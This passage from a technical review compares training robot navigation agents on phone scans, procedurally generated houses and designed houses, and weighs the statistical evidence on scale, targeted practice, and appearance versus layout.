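The largest gains from a scan come from *One Scan is Enough* (Yu, Long and colleagues, October 2026), a paper on robots that follow spoken-style instructions. The team scanned five buildings with an iPhone, which took 9 to 20 minutes each. Their software reconstructs each building by Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs and quickly renders photorealistic views of it. A program plans 300 training routes per building, and a multimodal language model writes an instruction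 for each from the rendered views. The instruction may describe the route, name an object to find, or state a need such as somewhere to sit. The policy then trains on rewards computed from the map for progress along the route, distance from obstacles and stopping in the right place.

In 200 runs on a real robot, the policy's success rate rose from 25% to 85%. Fine-tuning the same policy on 20 human-driven demonstrations per building raised it only to 49%. In another 100 runs, in parts of the buildings that the team had left out of the scan, the policy succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 22% before any training on the buildings and 41% with the demonstrations.

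The 82% complicates the case for aiming, because a policy that benefited mainly from knowing the floor plan should have done much worse in rooms where it had never practised. The rest of a building may look like the scanned part, in which case the scan still helped because it came from that building. But the training may also have taught general skills, such as how to steer this robot and when to stop, that a scan of any building could teach. Yu and colleagues did not train a policy on scans of other buildings, so their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

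Broad and aimed training can also work in sequence. *Splat2Act* (2026) builds digital copies of a user's rooms for a robot that picks up objects. Policies adapted by training broadly in the captured scene and then on the user's particular case did 17.5 points better than policies trained directly on that case.

### Aiming at an agent's weaknesses

Aiming at an agent requires no scan of the target. Zhang and colleagues, whose diagnosis of failures in ProcTHOR houses came up earlier, built a full training system around it, called WEDGE. It works in four steps:

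1. **Diagnosis.** A language model proposes features that might predict failure and writes each one as a short program. For Gemini and Uni-NaVid, the most telling feature was the blind-path ratio, the share of the route that lies before the first view of the goal. If the route is 8 m long and the bed first becomes visible after 6 m, the ratio is 0.75.
2. **Testing.** Besides separating successes from failures, a feature must be computable for at least 95% of episodes, must not largely duplicate one already accepted, and must improve a statistical prediction of which episodes succeed.
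3. **Construction.** The program takes the strongest weakness and creates ProcTHOR episodes that show it. It can move the goal object within its room, choose a new starting point or generate a new house. It keeps an episode only if the feature falls in a range where the agent does worse than its own average.
4. **Selection.** The agent attempts each remaining episode five times, and the program keeps the episodes that it solves two or three times.

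The last step aims for episodes that are hard but not hopeless. If the agent solves an episode with probability $p$, the chance that the program keeps it is

$$10p^2(1-p)^3 + 10p^3(1-p)^2 = 10p^2(1-p)^2$$

The probability of keeping an episode is 62.5% for $p = 0.5$ and only 8.1% for $p = 0.1$ or $p = 0.9$. The rule therefore removes most episodes that are very easy or nearly impossible, but it also loses more than a third of the ideal ones.

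Selection kept 668 of the 4,215 episodes built for the ProcTHOR-trained policy. After training on those 668, the policy succeeded in 85.4% of test episodes, compared with 84.4% after training on all 4,215. The one-point gap is within the noise for 1,550 test episodes, but the result does show that 16% of the episodes were enough to match training on the full set.

The ProcTHOR policy then continued its reinforcement learning for 10 million steps, while Uni-NaVid trained on 2,480 of its own successful runs. Google does not release Gemini's weights, so Zhang and colleagues added a description of one successful run to its instructions. According to the description, the run succeeded because the agent made long, committed moves through openings and did not turn back and forth after hitting a wall. A second round repeated the whole process, starting with a new diagnosis.

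### What the practice did for scores on scans

The team tested Uni-NaVid and Gemini in HM3D after this practice in ProcTHOR, with no further training on scans. Two other versions of each agent had the same amount of practice, one on random ProcTHOR episodes and the other on episodes chosen only because the agent had failed them before. The table gives success rates.

| Practice in ProcTHOR | Uni-NaVid, ProcTHOR | Uni-NaVid, HM3D | Gemini, ProcTHOR | Gemini, HM3D |
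|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 69.2% | 41.0% | 57.9% |
| Random episodes | 46.6% | 67.1% | 40.7% | 58.0% |
| Previously failed episodes | 53.1% | 69.0% | 41.8% | 60.9% |
| WEDGE, one round | 54.5% | 71.4% | 43.7% | 63.5% |
| WEDGE, two rounds | 55.7% | 73.4% | 44.3% | 64.2% |

Targeted practice came first in every column, and random practice made Uni-NaVid worse in both kinds of scene. The gains on HM3D are small enough for sampling error to matter, though. For a success rate $p$ over $n$ independent episodes, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Uni-NaVid had 1,000 HM3D episodes, so each of its scores has a standard error of about 1.4 or 1.5 points, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2 points. Uni-NaVid's gain of 4.2 points from targeted practice is therefore about two standard errors, and the 6.3-point lead of targeted over random practice is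 about three.

Gemini's scores come from 300 HM3D episodes, so each has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and a difference between two scores has one of about 4 points. Its gain of 6.3 points is about 1.6 standard errors, and its lead of 3.3 points over practice on failed episodes is less than one. The comparisons are probably somewhat more precise if all versions of an agent ran the same episodes. But these errors leave out chance variation from the single training run and from the one example the team chose for Gemini.

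When Zhang and colleagues raised the share of the hardest episodes in Uni-NaVid's training from 12.1% to 25.1%, its success rate on HM3D fell from 70.0% to 69.2%. The drop is also within the noise, but it gives no sign that training on more hard episodes helps.

Even if the gains are real, they don't show the usual kind of transfer from generated houses to scans. Uni-NaVid had already trained on HM3D, so its rise from 69.2% to 73.4% shows that well-chosen generated episodes can improve an agent that learned in scans. The team could not get Uni-NaVid's original training data to mix with the new episodes, which may be why random practice hurt it. The team gave Gemini no navigation training and never changed its weights. The agent closest to the 2022 experiment is the policy trained only in ProcTHOR. It rose from 82.1% to 85.6% in ProcTHOR after two rounds, but Zhang and colleagues give no HM3D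 score for it, so whether aimed practice would help such an agent in scans is unknown.

### The cost of aiming

Aiming training scenes at specific buildings means repeating the work for each one. A company with 10,000 customers would need 10,000 scans and 10,000 copies of the policy. At Phone2Proc's speed, generating the houses alone would take 100 graphics cards about 33 days, and fine-tuning used three or four cloud machines per building. This is affordable, but Yu and colleagues advise a new scan whenever a layout changes substantially, and each of their scans also needed some manual alignment.

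Scans can also fail or raise privacy concerns. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) warns in its notes to the Phone2Proc code that the generator cannot work out the floor plan unless the scanned walls form a closed loop. Yu and colleagues point out that photorealistic scans of private rooms may contain people or documents. Phone2Proc's template reveals much less because it holds only walls and boxes.

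The computing time and fees for WEDGE depend on the number of agents, not the number of homes. The diagnosis takes about ten calls to a language model. A full round took about one day on one graphics card for the ProcTHOR policy, two for Uni-NaVid, and half a day plus about $110 in fees for Gemini. Using the diagnosis to target the search halved the trial runs needed to find the same number of hard goal placements, from 42,000 to 21,000.

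A diagnosis also goes out of date as the agent improves. After one round, Gemini's main weakness changed from long blind paths to goals in small rooms of large houses. The method needs a simulator that can measure and rearrange a house. This is easy in ProcTHOR but not in a scan, where furniture such as a bed is part of the mesh.

### A better general agent

Using a better network may help as much as training with a scan of the test building. Zeng and colleagues trained PoliFormer in the ordinary ProcTHOR-10K houses, with a stronger frozen encoder, DINOv2, and a memory that covers the whole episode. Without a scan of the test homes, it succeeded in 12 of 15 real tasks on a LoCoBot, compared with 10 for Phone2Proc, which uses a scan, and 4 for the older ProcTHOR agent. With so few tasks, the lead over Phone2Proc could easily be chance, but the lead over the ProcTHOR agent probably is not.

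The two improvements can be combined, since PoliFormer could also continue training in variations of a scanned home. Strong general agents do not always do well without a scan. In Yu and colleagues' five buildings, five general navigation models, including Uni-NaVid, followed instructions successfully in only 18% to 22% of real runs.

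## Does adding more generated houses keep helping?

So far, adding more generated houses has kept helping agents in test scenes that resemble the training houses but has done very little for them in scans. An agent that must work without a scan of the building depends on its general training, and houses are the easiest part of that training to produce. At ProcTHOR's speed, generating a million would take about four days. If every extra batch made agents a little better in real homes, enough computing time would close the gap between their performance in simulated and real homes. Supporters of wide random variation expect something like this, while Khanna and colleagues argue that the benefit soon runs out.

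### From ten houses to ten thousand

Deitke and colleagues trained separate copies of the same agent design in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 ProcTHOR houses and tested each one zero-shot. The table gives their success rates.

| Training houses | AI2-iTHOR | RoboTHOR | ArchitecTHOR | HM3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.7% | 8.5% | 11.3% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 42.0% | 20.9% | 18.6% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% | 33.1% | 17.2% | 4.7% |
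| 10,000 | 64.9% | 44.5% | 27.0% | 9.7% |

On AI2-iTHOR and RoboTHOR, every tenfold increase in houses added 11 to 13 points, with no sign of levelling off. If the pattern held, increasing to 100,000 houses would add about 12 points on each test, but another 12 would take a million.

The other two columns are uneven. Success on ArchitecTHOR dipped slightly between 100 and 1,000 houses, although SPL rose at every step, from 0.077 to 0.185. The agent trained in 100 houses did best on HM3D, and the one trained in 1,000 did less than half as well. That drop is too large to come from the choice of test episodes. The team reports a single score for each house count, so differences between training runs might explain it. The only safe conclusion from the HM3D column is that ten houses are too few.

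Each agent trained until it succeeded in 80% of its training episodes, which complicates the comparison. An agent with ten houses can reach 80% by memorising where the beds are, probably long before an agent with 10,000 houses does. Agents with more houses therefore probably trained for longer, and some of their gain may come from the extra practice.

The team also switched off the shuffling of object materials for this test, so more houses meant more combinations of colour and texture. With shuffling on, even ten houses would have looked different between episodes, and the 10,000-house agent's lead would probably have been smaller.

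### The same test with a fixed training budget

Swain and colleagues avoided the stopping-rule problem by giving every policy the same amount of training and varying only the number of EnvDreamer scenes, so a policy with more scenes saw each one less often.

| Training scenes | AI2-iTHOR | RoboTHOR | ArchitecTHOR | HM3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 70.3% | 42.1% | 24.2% | 7.9% |
| 10,000 | 72.6% | 47.2% | 27.3% | 8.4% |
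| 15,000 | 74.8% | 51.9% | 30.1% | 9.0% |
| 20,000 | 76.9% | 56.8% | 32.9% | 9.7% |

The gains in this paper are surprisingly large and regular, but the scores are weaker evidence than that regularity suggests. Doubling from 10,000 to 20,000 scenes added 9.6 points on RoboTHOR, nearly three times the gain expected from the ProcTHOR trend. However, the paper's labels are unreliable elsewhere, and its largest training set has all 20,000 scenes even though its standard split reserves 4,000 of them for validation and testing.

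Even if these gains are taken at face value, adding more generated houses would probably help little on scans. Quadrupling the number of scenes added 1.8 points on HM3D. If the gain continued linearly, an agent would need about 340,000 more scenes to succeed in half of its HM3D episodes. EnvDreamer takes two to five minutes per scene, so generating them one at a time would take about 1.3 to 3.2 years. If each doubling instead kept adding 0.9 points, the agent would need about 45 doublings, which is infeasible.

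### Overfitting and the gap that remains

An agent's failures in a new set of scenes can be split into three parts. Let $F_n$ be its failure rate in its $n$ training houses, $F_P$ its failure rate in new houses from the same generator, and $F_Q$ its failure rate in the target scenes. Then

$$F_Q = F_n + (F_P - F_n) + (F_Q - F_P)$$

The first term is what the agent fails to learn even in its training houses. The second is overfitting to those houses, which shrinks as more are added because the agent can't memorise them all. The third is the gap between the generator and the target scenes, which drawing more houses from the same generator does not narrow.

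The ProcTHOR agent that Khanna and colleagues trained failed in 19.3% of episodes in unseen ProcTHOR houses and 87.5% of HM3D episodes, so the third term is 68.2 percentage points. If unlimited houses and training removed every failure in ProcTHOR but left the third term unchanged, the agent would still succeed in only 31.8% of HM3D episodes.

The third term could shrink, though, because an agent trained in more houses may cope better with unfamiliar rooms, as supporters of random variation expect. The term is probably already small for AI2-iTHOR and RoboTHOR, since both share ProcTHOR's renderer and AI2-iTHOR also shares its furniture. Overfitting is then a larger share of the problem, which explains why results on these two benchmarks improve so steadily with extra houses.

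### 122 designed houses against 10,000 generated ones

The most direct evidence on scans comes from Khanna and colleagues, who ran their comparison in Habitat. They trained the same kind of agent on each of five sets of houses, three times per set, until scores in unseen houses of the same kind stopped rising, which took up to about 200 million steps. They kept the version of each agent with the best SPL in those unseen houses, so they did not use the target scenes to choose it. The table gives average success rates. The two agents trained in scans have scores only for scans.

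| Trained in | AI2-iTHOR | ProcTHOR | HSSD | MP3D | HM3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2-iTHOR (64 rooms) | 78.1% | 29.8% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| ProcTHOR (10,000 houses) | 67.0% | 80.7% | 31.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| HSSD (122 houses) | 27.5% | 9.6% | 54.8% | 14.4% | 19.2% |
| MP3D (56 scans) | – | – | – | 32.1% | 32.0% |
| HM3D (145 scans) | – | – | – | 30.8% | 48.1% |

The 122 HSSD houses prepared agents for scans better than 10,000 ProcTHOR houses did. The lead on HM3D is 6.6 points, about six times its standard error over the three runs, so it is unlikely to be luck. The lead on MP3D is similar. (The paper's text gives 12.6% for HSSD on MP3D in one place, but its results table and a later comparison both have 14.4%.)

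The team also trained agents only in 122 ProcTHOR houses, chosen to match HSSD's floor areas as closely as possible. The agents compare as follows on HM3D.

| Training scenes | Success on HM3D | Share of the HM3D-trained agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| 145 HM3D scans | 48.1% | 100% |
| 56 MP3D scans | 32.0% | 66% |
| 122 HSSD houses | 19.2% | 40% |
| 10,000 ProcTHOR houses | 12.5% | 26% |
| 122 ProcTHOR houses, matched for area | 9.3% | 19% |

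With the number of houses and their area matched, HSSD's score is about twice ProcTHOR's. Using 82 times as many ProcTHOR houses adds only 3.2 points, or about 1.7 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, matching the score from 122 HSSD houses would take roughly 100 million ProcTHOR houses.

That extrapolation is rough, partly because the 122 ProcTHOR houses are not a typical sample. HSSD houses are almost four times as large as ProcTHOR's on average, so matching them meant picking unusually large ProcTHOR houses. If larger houses are better for training, training on 122 typical ones would have produced lower scores, and the benefit of going to 10,000 would look bigger.

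In the MP3D row, an agent trained on only 56 scanned buildings, some of them offices and churches, did far better on HM3D than agents trained on ProcTHOR or HSSD. Using HSSD instead of the 10,000 ProcTHOR houses closes less than a fifth of the performance gap to training on HM3D scans.

### Where the designed houses lose

HSSD's advantage does not extend to other synthetic scenes. The HSSD agent succeeded in only 9.6% of ProcTHOR episodes, 12% of the ProcTHOR agent's success rate there. The ProcTHOR agent succeeded in 31.5% of HSSD episodes, 58% of the HSSD agent's own rate. Test difficulty can't explain the HSSD agent's poor result, since ProcTHOR episodes tend to be shorter and easier. The ProcTHOR agent's good result can't be explained by shared furniture either, since HSSD has its own models. Training in 10,000 houses seems to have helped the ProcTHOR agent generalize somewhat, but much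 more to clean synthetic scenes than to scans.

The HSSD agent scored only 54.8% in unseen HSSD houses, probably because it overfitted to its 122 training houses. The experiment shows that adding more houses like ProcTHOR's brings little improvement, but this low score suggests that adding more like HSSD's would help more.

Fine-tuning on HM3D removed the differences. The agents pretrained on 10,000 ProcTHOR houses and on 122 HSSD houses both matched an agent trained only in scans, with the HSSD agent reaching 48.2%. Pretraining on just 60 houses was also enough to match it, at 48.1% for HSSD and 47.9% for ProcTHOR. The number and kind of synthetic houses therefore matter mainly to developers who have no scans to train on.

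### What "realism" includes

Khanna and colleagues conclude that realism matters more than the number of scenes. But their comparison matches the two sets only on area, so "realism" covers all the other differences between them, including HSSD's far larger object library, its layouts and its images.

ProcTHOR's small object library is the most likely reason for the weak gain. Going from 122 to 10,000 houses added many rooms but little or no new furniture, because every house draws on the same library. The result may show only that rearranging the same furniture stops helping. If so, houses generated with ProcTHOR's crude placement rules and HSSD's furniture might work nearly as well as HSSD. Supporters of scale could then accept all the reported results and argue that the team should have scaled up the object library instead of the number of houses.

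The comparison also covers only one kind of agent, as the team acknowledges. *MetaScenes* (2025) describes a similar test with an agent that uses the *SPOC* (2023) design and learns by imitating shortest paths in simulation. The researchers trained it on ProcTHOR houses, on replicas of real scans built from separate 3D models, or on both. They report that the replicas improved results in unseen real scenes, while training on ProcTHOR was more likely to cause overfitting. Some of the test scenes came from the same collection as the replicas, which favours the replicas. The replicas also differ from ProcTHOR in both objects and arrangement, so this test can't separate the effects of the two either.

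### Harder houses instead of more houses

Some policies take no colour input, which makes it easier to measure the effect of extra layouts. Liu and colleagues trained one such policy, a map-based search policy, on 40, 80 and 120 houses and tested it in 36 HM3D homes. Success was 33.7%, 32.5% and 32.9% when the training houses were real scans, and 32.5%, 32.7% and 33.5% when they were houses whose furniture the team had placed at random. Neither the number of houses nor their source made much difference, probably because the search policy contributes only a small part of such an agent's success.

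Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GLEAM*, found that adding scenes kept helping for longer on a related task. They trained a simulated drone with a depth camera to explore and map as much of an unknown building as possible. Coverage of 128 unseen scenes from ProcTHOR, HSSD, Gibson and MP3D rose with each increase in training scenes from 32 to 1,024, for a total gain of 8.6 points.

House size mattered too. Training in 192 ProcTHOR houses with at least ten rooms gave 63.2% coverage, slightly more than the 61.7% from 416 houses with fewer than six rooms. Using 896 ProcTHOR houses raised coverage to 65.5%, and adding 128 scenes from HSSD and Gibson brought it to 66.5%. But two older exploration agents that Chen and colleagues trained in 32 large scenes did well in ten-room houses and poorly in five-room ones.

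The benefit of training again shrinks in scans of real buildings. In the ProcTHOR and HSSD test scenes, the policy trained on all 1,024 scenes covered 76.0%, against 61.6% for a rule that sends the drone to the nearest edge of the explored area. In the Gibson and MP3D scans, the policy covered 47.0% and the rule 46.2%, even though the policy had trained in some Gibson scans and took in no colour images.

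In *Collision-Free Humanoid Traversal in Cluttered Indoor Scenes*, Xue, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared easier with harder training scenes for a humanoid robot learning to cross a cluttered room by stepping over, ducking under or squeezing past obstacles. An attempt succeeded if the robot came within 10 cm of its target in five seconds without touching anything. The base training set was 5 by 5 m pieces of designed homes from 3D-FRONT. The team added generated boxes to these pieces, some rising from the floor, some hanging from the ceiling and some forming narrow gaps. They tested the policies in 30 artist-designed scenes, 15 easy and 15 hard, that no policy had trained in.

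| Training scenes | Easy test scenes | Hard test scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Designed rooms only | 62.0% | 1.2% |
| Plus some of the easier generated scenes | 78.6% | 12.3% |
| Plus all of the easier generated scenes | 83.1% | 26.4% |
| Plus all of the harder generated scenes instead | 95.2% | 66.7% |

Xue and colleagues say that the gains level off once the robot has learned the common layouts, and that harder scenes then bring the breakthrough. This fits the results in the easy test scenes, where the first batch of generated scenes added 16.6 points and the rest only 4.5. In the hard test scenes, however, the later scenes added more than the first batch. Scores varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 23 points, but the jump from 26.4% to 66.7% is large enough to support the main claim that the content of the extra scenes can matter more than their number.

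The robot senses obstacles through directions computed from a 3D map, so the result applies to a room's shape and not its appearance. The task is also only moving 2 m, which is much easier than finding a bed in an unfamiliar house, and learning to move takes fewer buildings than learning to search. Wei and colleagues found something similar for robots that travel to a given position. Training on ten scenes instead of one improved both success and SPL, but even the single-scene agent beat NavDP, an earlier navigation model.

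### A bigger network in the same houses

Agents may also stop improving because of their own limits. Zeng and colleagues trained PoliFormer and the agents they compared it with in the same 10,000 ProcTHOR houses, for 435 million steps each. PoliFormer succeeded in 68.3% of ArchitecTHOR episodes, 10 percentage points more than the next best, the codebook agent. The team changed one part of the network at a time, which shows where the improvement came from.

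| Image encoder | Layers after the encoder | Unseen ProcTHOR houses | ArchitecTHOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | small, with a recurrent memory | 67.7% | 55.8% |
| DINOv2, small version | small, with a recurrent memory | 73.1% | 60.8% |
| DINOv2, small version | larger, with a memory of every past step | 80.4% | 63.9% |
| DINOv2, larger version | larger, with a memory of every past step | 82.4% | 68.3% |

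The whole redesign added 12.5 points on ArchitecTHOR without any new houses, and about three quarters of that came from better image encoders. In the 2022 test, going from 1,000 to 10,000 houses added 9.8 points. The two experiments used different set-ups, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the older agent had clearly not learned everything there was to learn from 10,000 houses. A small network may therefore plateau where a larger one would keep improving.

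PoliFormer's other version, for the Stretch robot, trained on a much larger scale, in 150,000 ProcTHOR houses with about 40,000 assets. The assets come from *SPOC*, which selected 41,133 household models of 863 kinds, nearly all from Objaverse, a public collection of 3D models. PoliFormer found its goal in 85.5% of simulated episodes, against 57.0% for the SPOC agent. The houses can't explain this lead, because the SPOC agent trained in the same kind. Giving the SPOC agent 23 times as many demonstrations raised its score by only three points.

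PoliFormer's score on the Stretch task was still rising after about 700 million steps, which Zeng and colleagues take as a sign that more computing would help. They plotted the score against training steps, not against the number of houses or objects. They also did not report results for a Stretch agent trained in fewer houses or with the smaller object library, or an HM3D score for either robot's agent. The largest experiment in generated houses therefore does not show whether training in 150,000 houses improves performance on scans more than training in 10,000.

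### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would vary the number of houses and the number of objects separately. For example, researchers could train agents in 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 ProcTHOR houses, using either the original object library or the one with about 40,000 models. Training each combination three times would take 18 runs. Every run would use the same renderer, six goals, number of steps and HM3D test, with material shuffling on.

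In experiments by Khanna and colleagues, agents trained in ProcTHOR and HSSD had standard errors of 0.5 to 1 point over three runs, so a gap of 3 or 4 points between two combinations would be detectable. Habitat renders about 47,000 images a second in large ProcTHOR houses on eight graphics cards, so rendering 18 runs of 200 million steps would take less than a day, although training the networks would take much longer. Repeating the test with PoliFormer's larger network would show whether any plateau comes from the houses or from the agent.

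Another arm could separate the effect of HSSD's objects from that of its arrangements. Phone2Proc swaps a scanned sofa for another model of about the same size, and the same method could put ProcTHOR's furniture in HSSD's 122 houses and HSSD's furniture in ProcTHOR's. If agents did better with HSSD's furniture in both sets of houses, object variety would explain most of HSSD's lead, and developers should expand their object libraries before generating more floor plans. If HSSD's layouts kept their advantage with ProcTHOR's furniture, realistic layouts would be worth the effort to make. If every combination stayed below 20% on HM3D, the main obstacle would be something that more houses or furniture can't fix, such as how the scans look.

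## Is appearance or layout the larger obstacle?

Appearance is probably the larger obstacle for an agent that steers directly from camera images. An agent that searches on a map of labelled objects relies on its detector to handle appearance, so most of what it still has to learn concerns layout. The evidence is uneven. Several experiments vary appearance in a fixed building, but mostly with robots that only have to reach a given position, and few test layout with appearance removed.

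### A search policy that works only on labels

Liu and colleagues removed appearance as a factor by training only the part of an agent that decides where to search. The agent follows the SemExp design, so its search policy receives a floor map of labelled objects instead of pictures. The policy started from random weights. During training, the simulator supplied the labels, which were always correct, so wallpaper and lighting could not influence what the policy learned. In the test, a detector trained on everyday photographs supplied the labels. The detector makes mistakes, but every version of the policy used the same one.

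The team compared four sources of training houses. Its own houses join three to five SceneBloom rooms along a corridor. A second set has the same rooms and furniture but places every piece that stands on the floor at a random position and angle. In a third set, a language model generated the furniture positions directly. The fourth source was real buildings from HM3D. Each policy ran 1,000 episodes in 36 other HM3D homes, and each score below averages three training runs.

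| Training houses | 40 houses | 80 houses | 120 houses | Average | Gain over untrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HM3D scans | 33.7% | 32.5% | 32.9% | 33.0% | 3.3 points |
| SceneBloom, furniture at random | 32.5% | 32.7% | 33.5% | 32.9% | 3.2 points |
| Furniture placed by a language model | 34.0% | 34.1% | 34.4% | 34.2% | 4.5 points |
| SceneBloom | 34.7% | 35.6% | 35.6% | 35.3% | 5.6 points |

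An untrained policy scored 29.7%. Relative to that baseline, training on the SceneBloom houses improved the score 1.7 times as much as training on the scans, even though the scans came from the same collection as the test homes. Shuffling the furniture in the SceneBloom houses eliminated that lead. The shuffled houses had the same rooms and objects as the originals, so the 2.4-point difference between them measures the effect of arranging furniture sensibly.

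With 1,000 episodes, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 2.1 points. By this measure, the lead over scans is only about one standard error, but the evidence for it is somewhat stronger because all the policies ran the same episodes and the SceneBloom houses came first at every size. The 5.6-point gain over the untrained policy is better supported, at nearly three standard errors.

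### Split floors and cut-off searches

Random placement hurts partly because it can split a floor, which confines an episode to one side of the furniture. In the 80-house sets, the largest connected piece of floor covered 98.4% of the walkable area in the SceneBloom houses and 86.7% in the shuffled ones. In the single rooms that Liu and colleagues used for a later experiment, 41.1% of the training episodes with shuffled furniture took place in rooms with a split floor, compared with 2.0% for the original layouts. The typical route was 1.94 m in the split rooms and 2.27 m in shuffled rooms that stayed connected.

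The problem in scans is that the policy runs out of time more often. In the SceneBloom houses, 91.9% of training episodes ended because the policy chose to stop, compared with 75.0% in the scans. The rest reached the 500-step limit. The gap was widest when the nearest goal was at least 5 m away, at 88.7% in the houses and 65.9% in the scans. A search that runs out of time earns no reward for finding the goal, so the policy learns less from it.

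That explanation is plausible, but the stop rate also depends on how easy a house is. A few rooms along one corridor are simpler than a scanned home with stairs, holes in the mesh and wrongly labelled objects. If resemblance to the test homes mattered most, the scans should have given the best results, since their layouts are real. Instead, they did worse than the generated houses and only matched the houses with shuffled furniture. For this policy, how easy the houses are to learn from seems to matter more than how closely they resemble the test homes.

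Among agents that learn from camera images, the one that Khanna and colleagues trained in scans reached 48.1% on HM3D, while the one trained in ProcTHOR's generated houses reached 12.5%, a gap of 35.6 points. The gap disappears when the policy receives only labels. On the question of appearance versus layout, this contrast deserves more weight than any ranking within the table. It is still limited evidence, because the search policy contributes little to a label-only agent's success, so a bad layout could never have lowered that success much.

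### The same rooms through a camera

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned OVSegDT in their generated rooms. This policy takes colour images, the name of the goal object and a mask marking that object in the image, and it had already trained on 142 HM3D scans. They trained each version for another 128,000 steps, either in those scans or in 120 generated rooms, then tested it on 864 episodes in 36 unseen homes with goal categories that were new to it.

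In some of the generated rooms, the team added a row of tall wardrobes that hid the goal. After the agent turned a full circle at the start, the goal was still out of sight in 58.9% of the real test episodes, 0.8% of the plain SceneBloom episodes and 16.4% of the SceneBloom episodes with wardrobes.

The right-hand column below leaves out 233 test episodes in which a goal's label did not match the object, such as a mirror labelled as a picture.

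| Fine-tuned in | Success, all 864 episodes | Success, 631 cleaned episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 48.3% | 49.5% |
| 142 HM3D scans | 47.6% | 49.9% |
| SceneBloom, furniture at random | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| SceneBloom | 48.6% | 50.0% |
| Furniture at random, plus wardrobes | 48.3% | 50.5% |
| SceneBloom, plus wardrobes | 49.5% | 51.5% |

The standard error of a 48.5% success rate over 864 episodes is

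$$\sqrt{\frac{0.485\times 0.515}{864}} \approx 0.017$$

or 1.7 points, and for a gap between two independent scores it is about 2.4. No gap in the middle column reaches that. The gain from plain SceneBloom rooms, 0.3 points, amounts to fewer than three episodes, and the gain with wardrobes to about eleven.

This is a little too harsh, because all versions started from the same policy and ran the same episodes, so they often had the same outcomes. If two versions had different outcomes in 10% of episodes, the standard error of the gap between them would be $\sqrt{0.1/864}$, or 1.1 points, and the gain with wardrobes would be about one standard error. The gain grows to 2.0 points on the cleaned episodes, but this comes from rescoring the same runs.

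Sensible arrangements gave better results than random ones in all four pairs, with and without wardrobes and on both lists of episodes. The rooms in each pair share their furniture, textures and renderer, so this suggests that layout matters to a policy with a camera. Training lasted less than a thousandth of the 200 million steps that such agents often train for, so large effects were unlikely.

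### Spoiling the picture in an unchanged apartment

*RobustNav* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of appearance alone by corrupting the agents' camera images while leaving the 15 RoboTHOR apartments unchanged. The tasks were PointGoal navigation, where the robot knows its goal's position, and ObjectNav with 12 kinds of object. Each agent had a colour camera, either alone or with a depth sensor, and the corruption affected only the colour images. The table shows success rates, at the highest severity where severity was adjustable.

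| Colour picture | PointGoal, colour | PointGoal, colour and depth | ObjectNav, colour | ObjectNav, colour and depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 98.8% | 98.5% | 31.1% | 35.6% |
| Low light | 94.4% | 99.5% | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| Motion blur | 95.7% | 99.4% | 10.6% | 20.3% |
| Cracked lens | 82.1% | 95.7% | 7.2% | 24.3% |
| Out of focus | 75.9% | 99.1% | 5.0% | 19.2% |
| Speckle noise | 67.4% | 98.7% | 9.0% | 18.6% |
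| Field of view halved | 42.5% | 89.1% | 9.8% | 9.9% |
| Dirt or water on the lens | 33.6% | 98.9% | 6.8% | 21.1% |

A robot that knows where its goal is and can measure distances hardly needs colour images, but one that has to find a mug does. The colour-only ObjectNav agent lost about two thirds of its successes or more under every kind of damage. In the same apartments and with the same kind of network, low light lowered the PointGoal agent's score by 4 points and the ObjectNav agent's by 20. Adding a depth sensor reduced the ObjectNav loss but did not prevent it, since depth does little to distinguish small objects such as a mug and a vase.

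Part of the loss comes at the end of the search, when the agent must recognise the goal and stop. Chattopadhyay and colleagues gave the colour-only agent a perfect stopping rule, which ended the episode as soon as the goal was in range. Success rose from 31.1% to 38.2% with undamaged images, and from 4.6% to 18.5% with out-of-focus images and drifting wheels. A gap of about 20 points remained. Drifting wheels alone had lowered success by little more than a point, so the blur must have impaired the search as well as the recognition of the goal.

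The PointGoal agent recovered quickly with rewarded training. After about 166,000 steps, its success rate was back to 91.8% with a dirty lens and 97.2% with an out-of-focus one. Varying the training images in advance was less reliable. Random crops, shifts and colour changes raised success from 42.5% to 71.7% with the halved field of view, but lowered it from 33.6% to 23.9% with the dirty lens.

These numbers measure how sensitive agents are to image changes such as a dirty lens, not how much images of a scanned home differ from those of a generated house. The redecorated ProcTHOR house of Srivastava and colleagues is a closer test of that difference, and there too an encoder trained with its policy lost 64 points with the floor plan unchanged. *NavTrust* (2026) reports that seven recent agents for finding objects or following instructions also lost much of their performance when the colour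 or depth images were damaged.

### Colour and depth across two sets of scans

In an earlier experiment, *Habitat* (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) compared sensors across two collections of scans, Gibson and MP3D. It trained PointGoal agents for 75 million steps in one collection, tested them in both, and scored them by SPL.

| Sensors | Trained and tested in Gibson | Trained in Gibson, tested in MP3D | Trained and tested in MP3D |
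|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Depth | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Colour and depth | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

The scores support a narrower claim than Savva and colleagues' conclusion that only agents with depth sensors generalise well. Moving from Gibson to MP3D lowered SPL by 14% for the depth agent and 13% for the colour agent, so the colour agent did no worse proportionally. However, the colour agent had little visual skill to lose, because it barely used its camera. It scored 0.46 in Gibson, close to the 0.42 that a blind agent, which knew only its own position and the goal's, achieved by following walls.

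Comparing depth alone with depth plus colour is cleaner, since both agents faced the same buildings. Adding colour lowered the score everywhere and widened the drop between the two sets from 0.11 to 0.17. The policy could overfit to the colour images. Scores varied between training runs by about 0.015 for depth and 0.028 for depth plus colour, so the extra drop of 0.06 is only suggestive.

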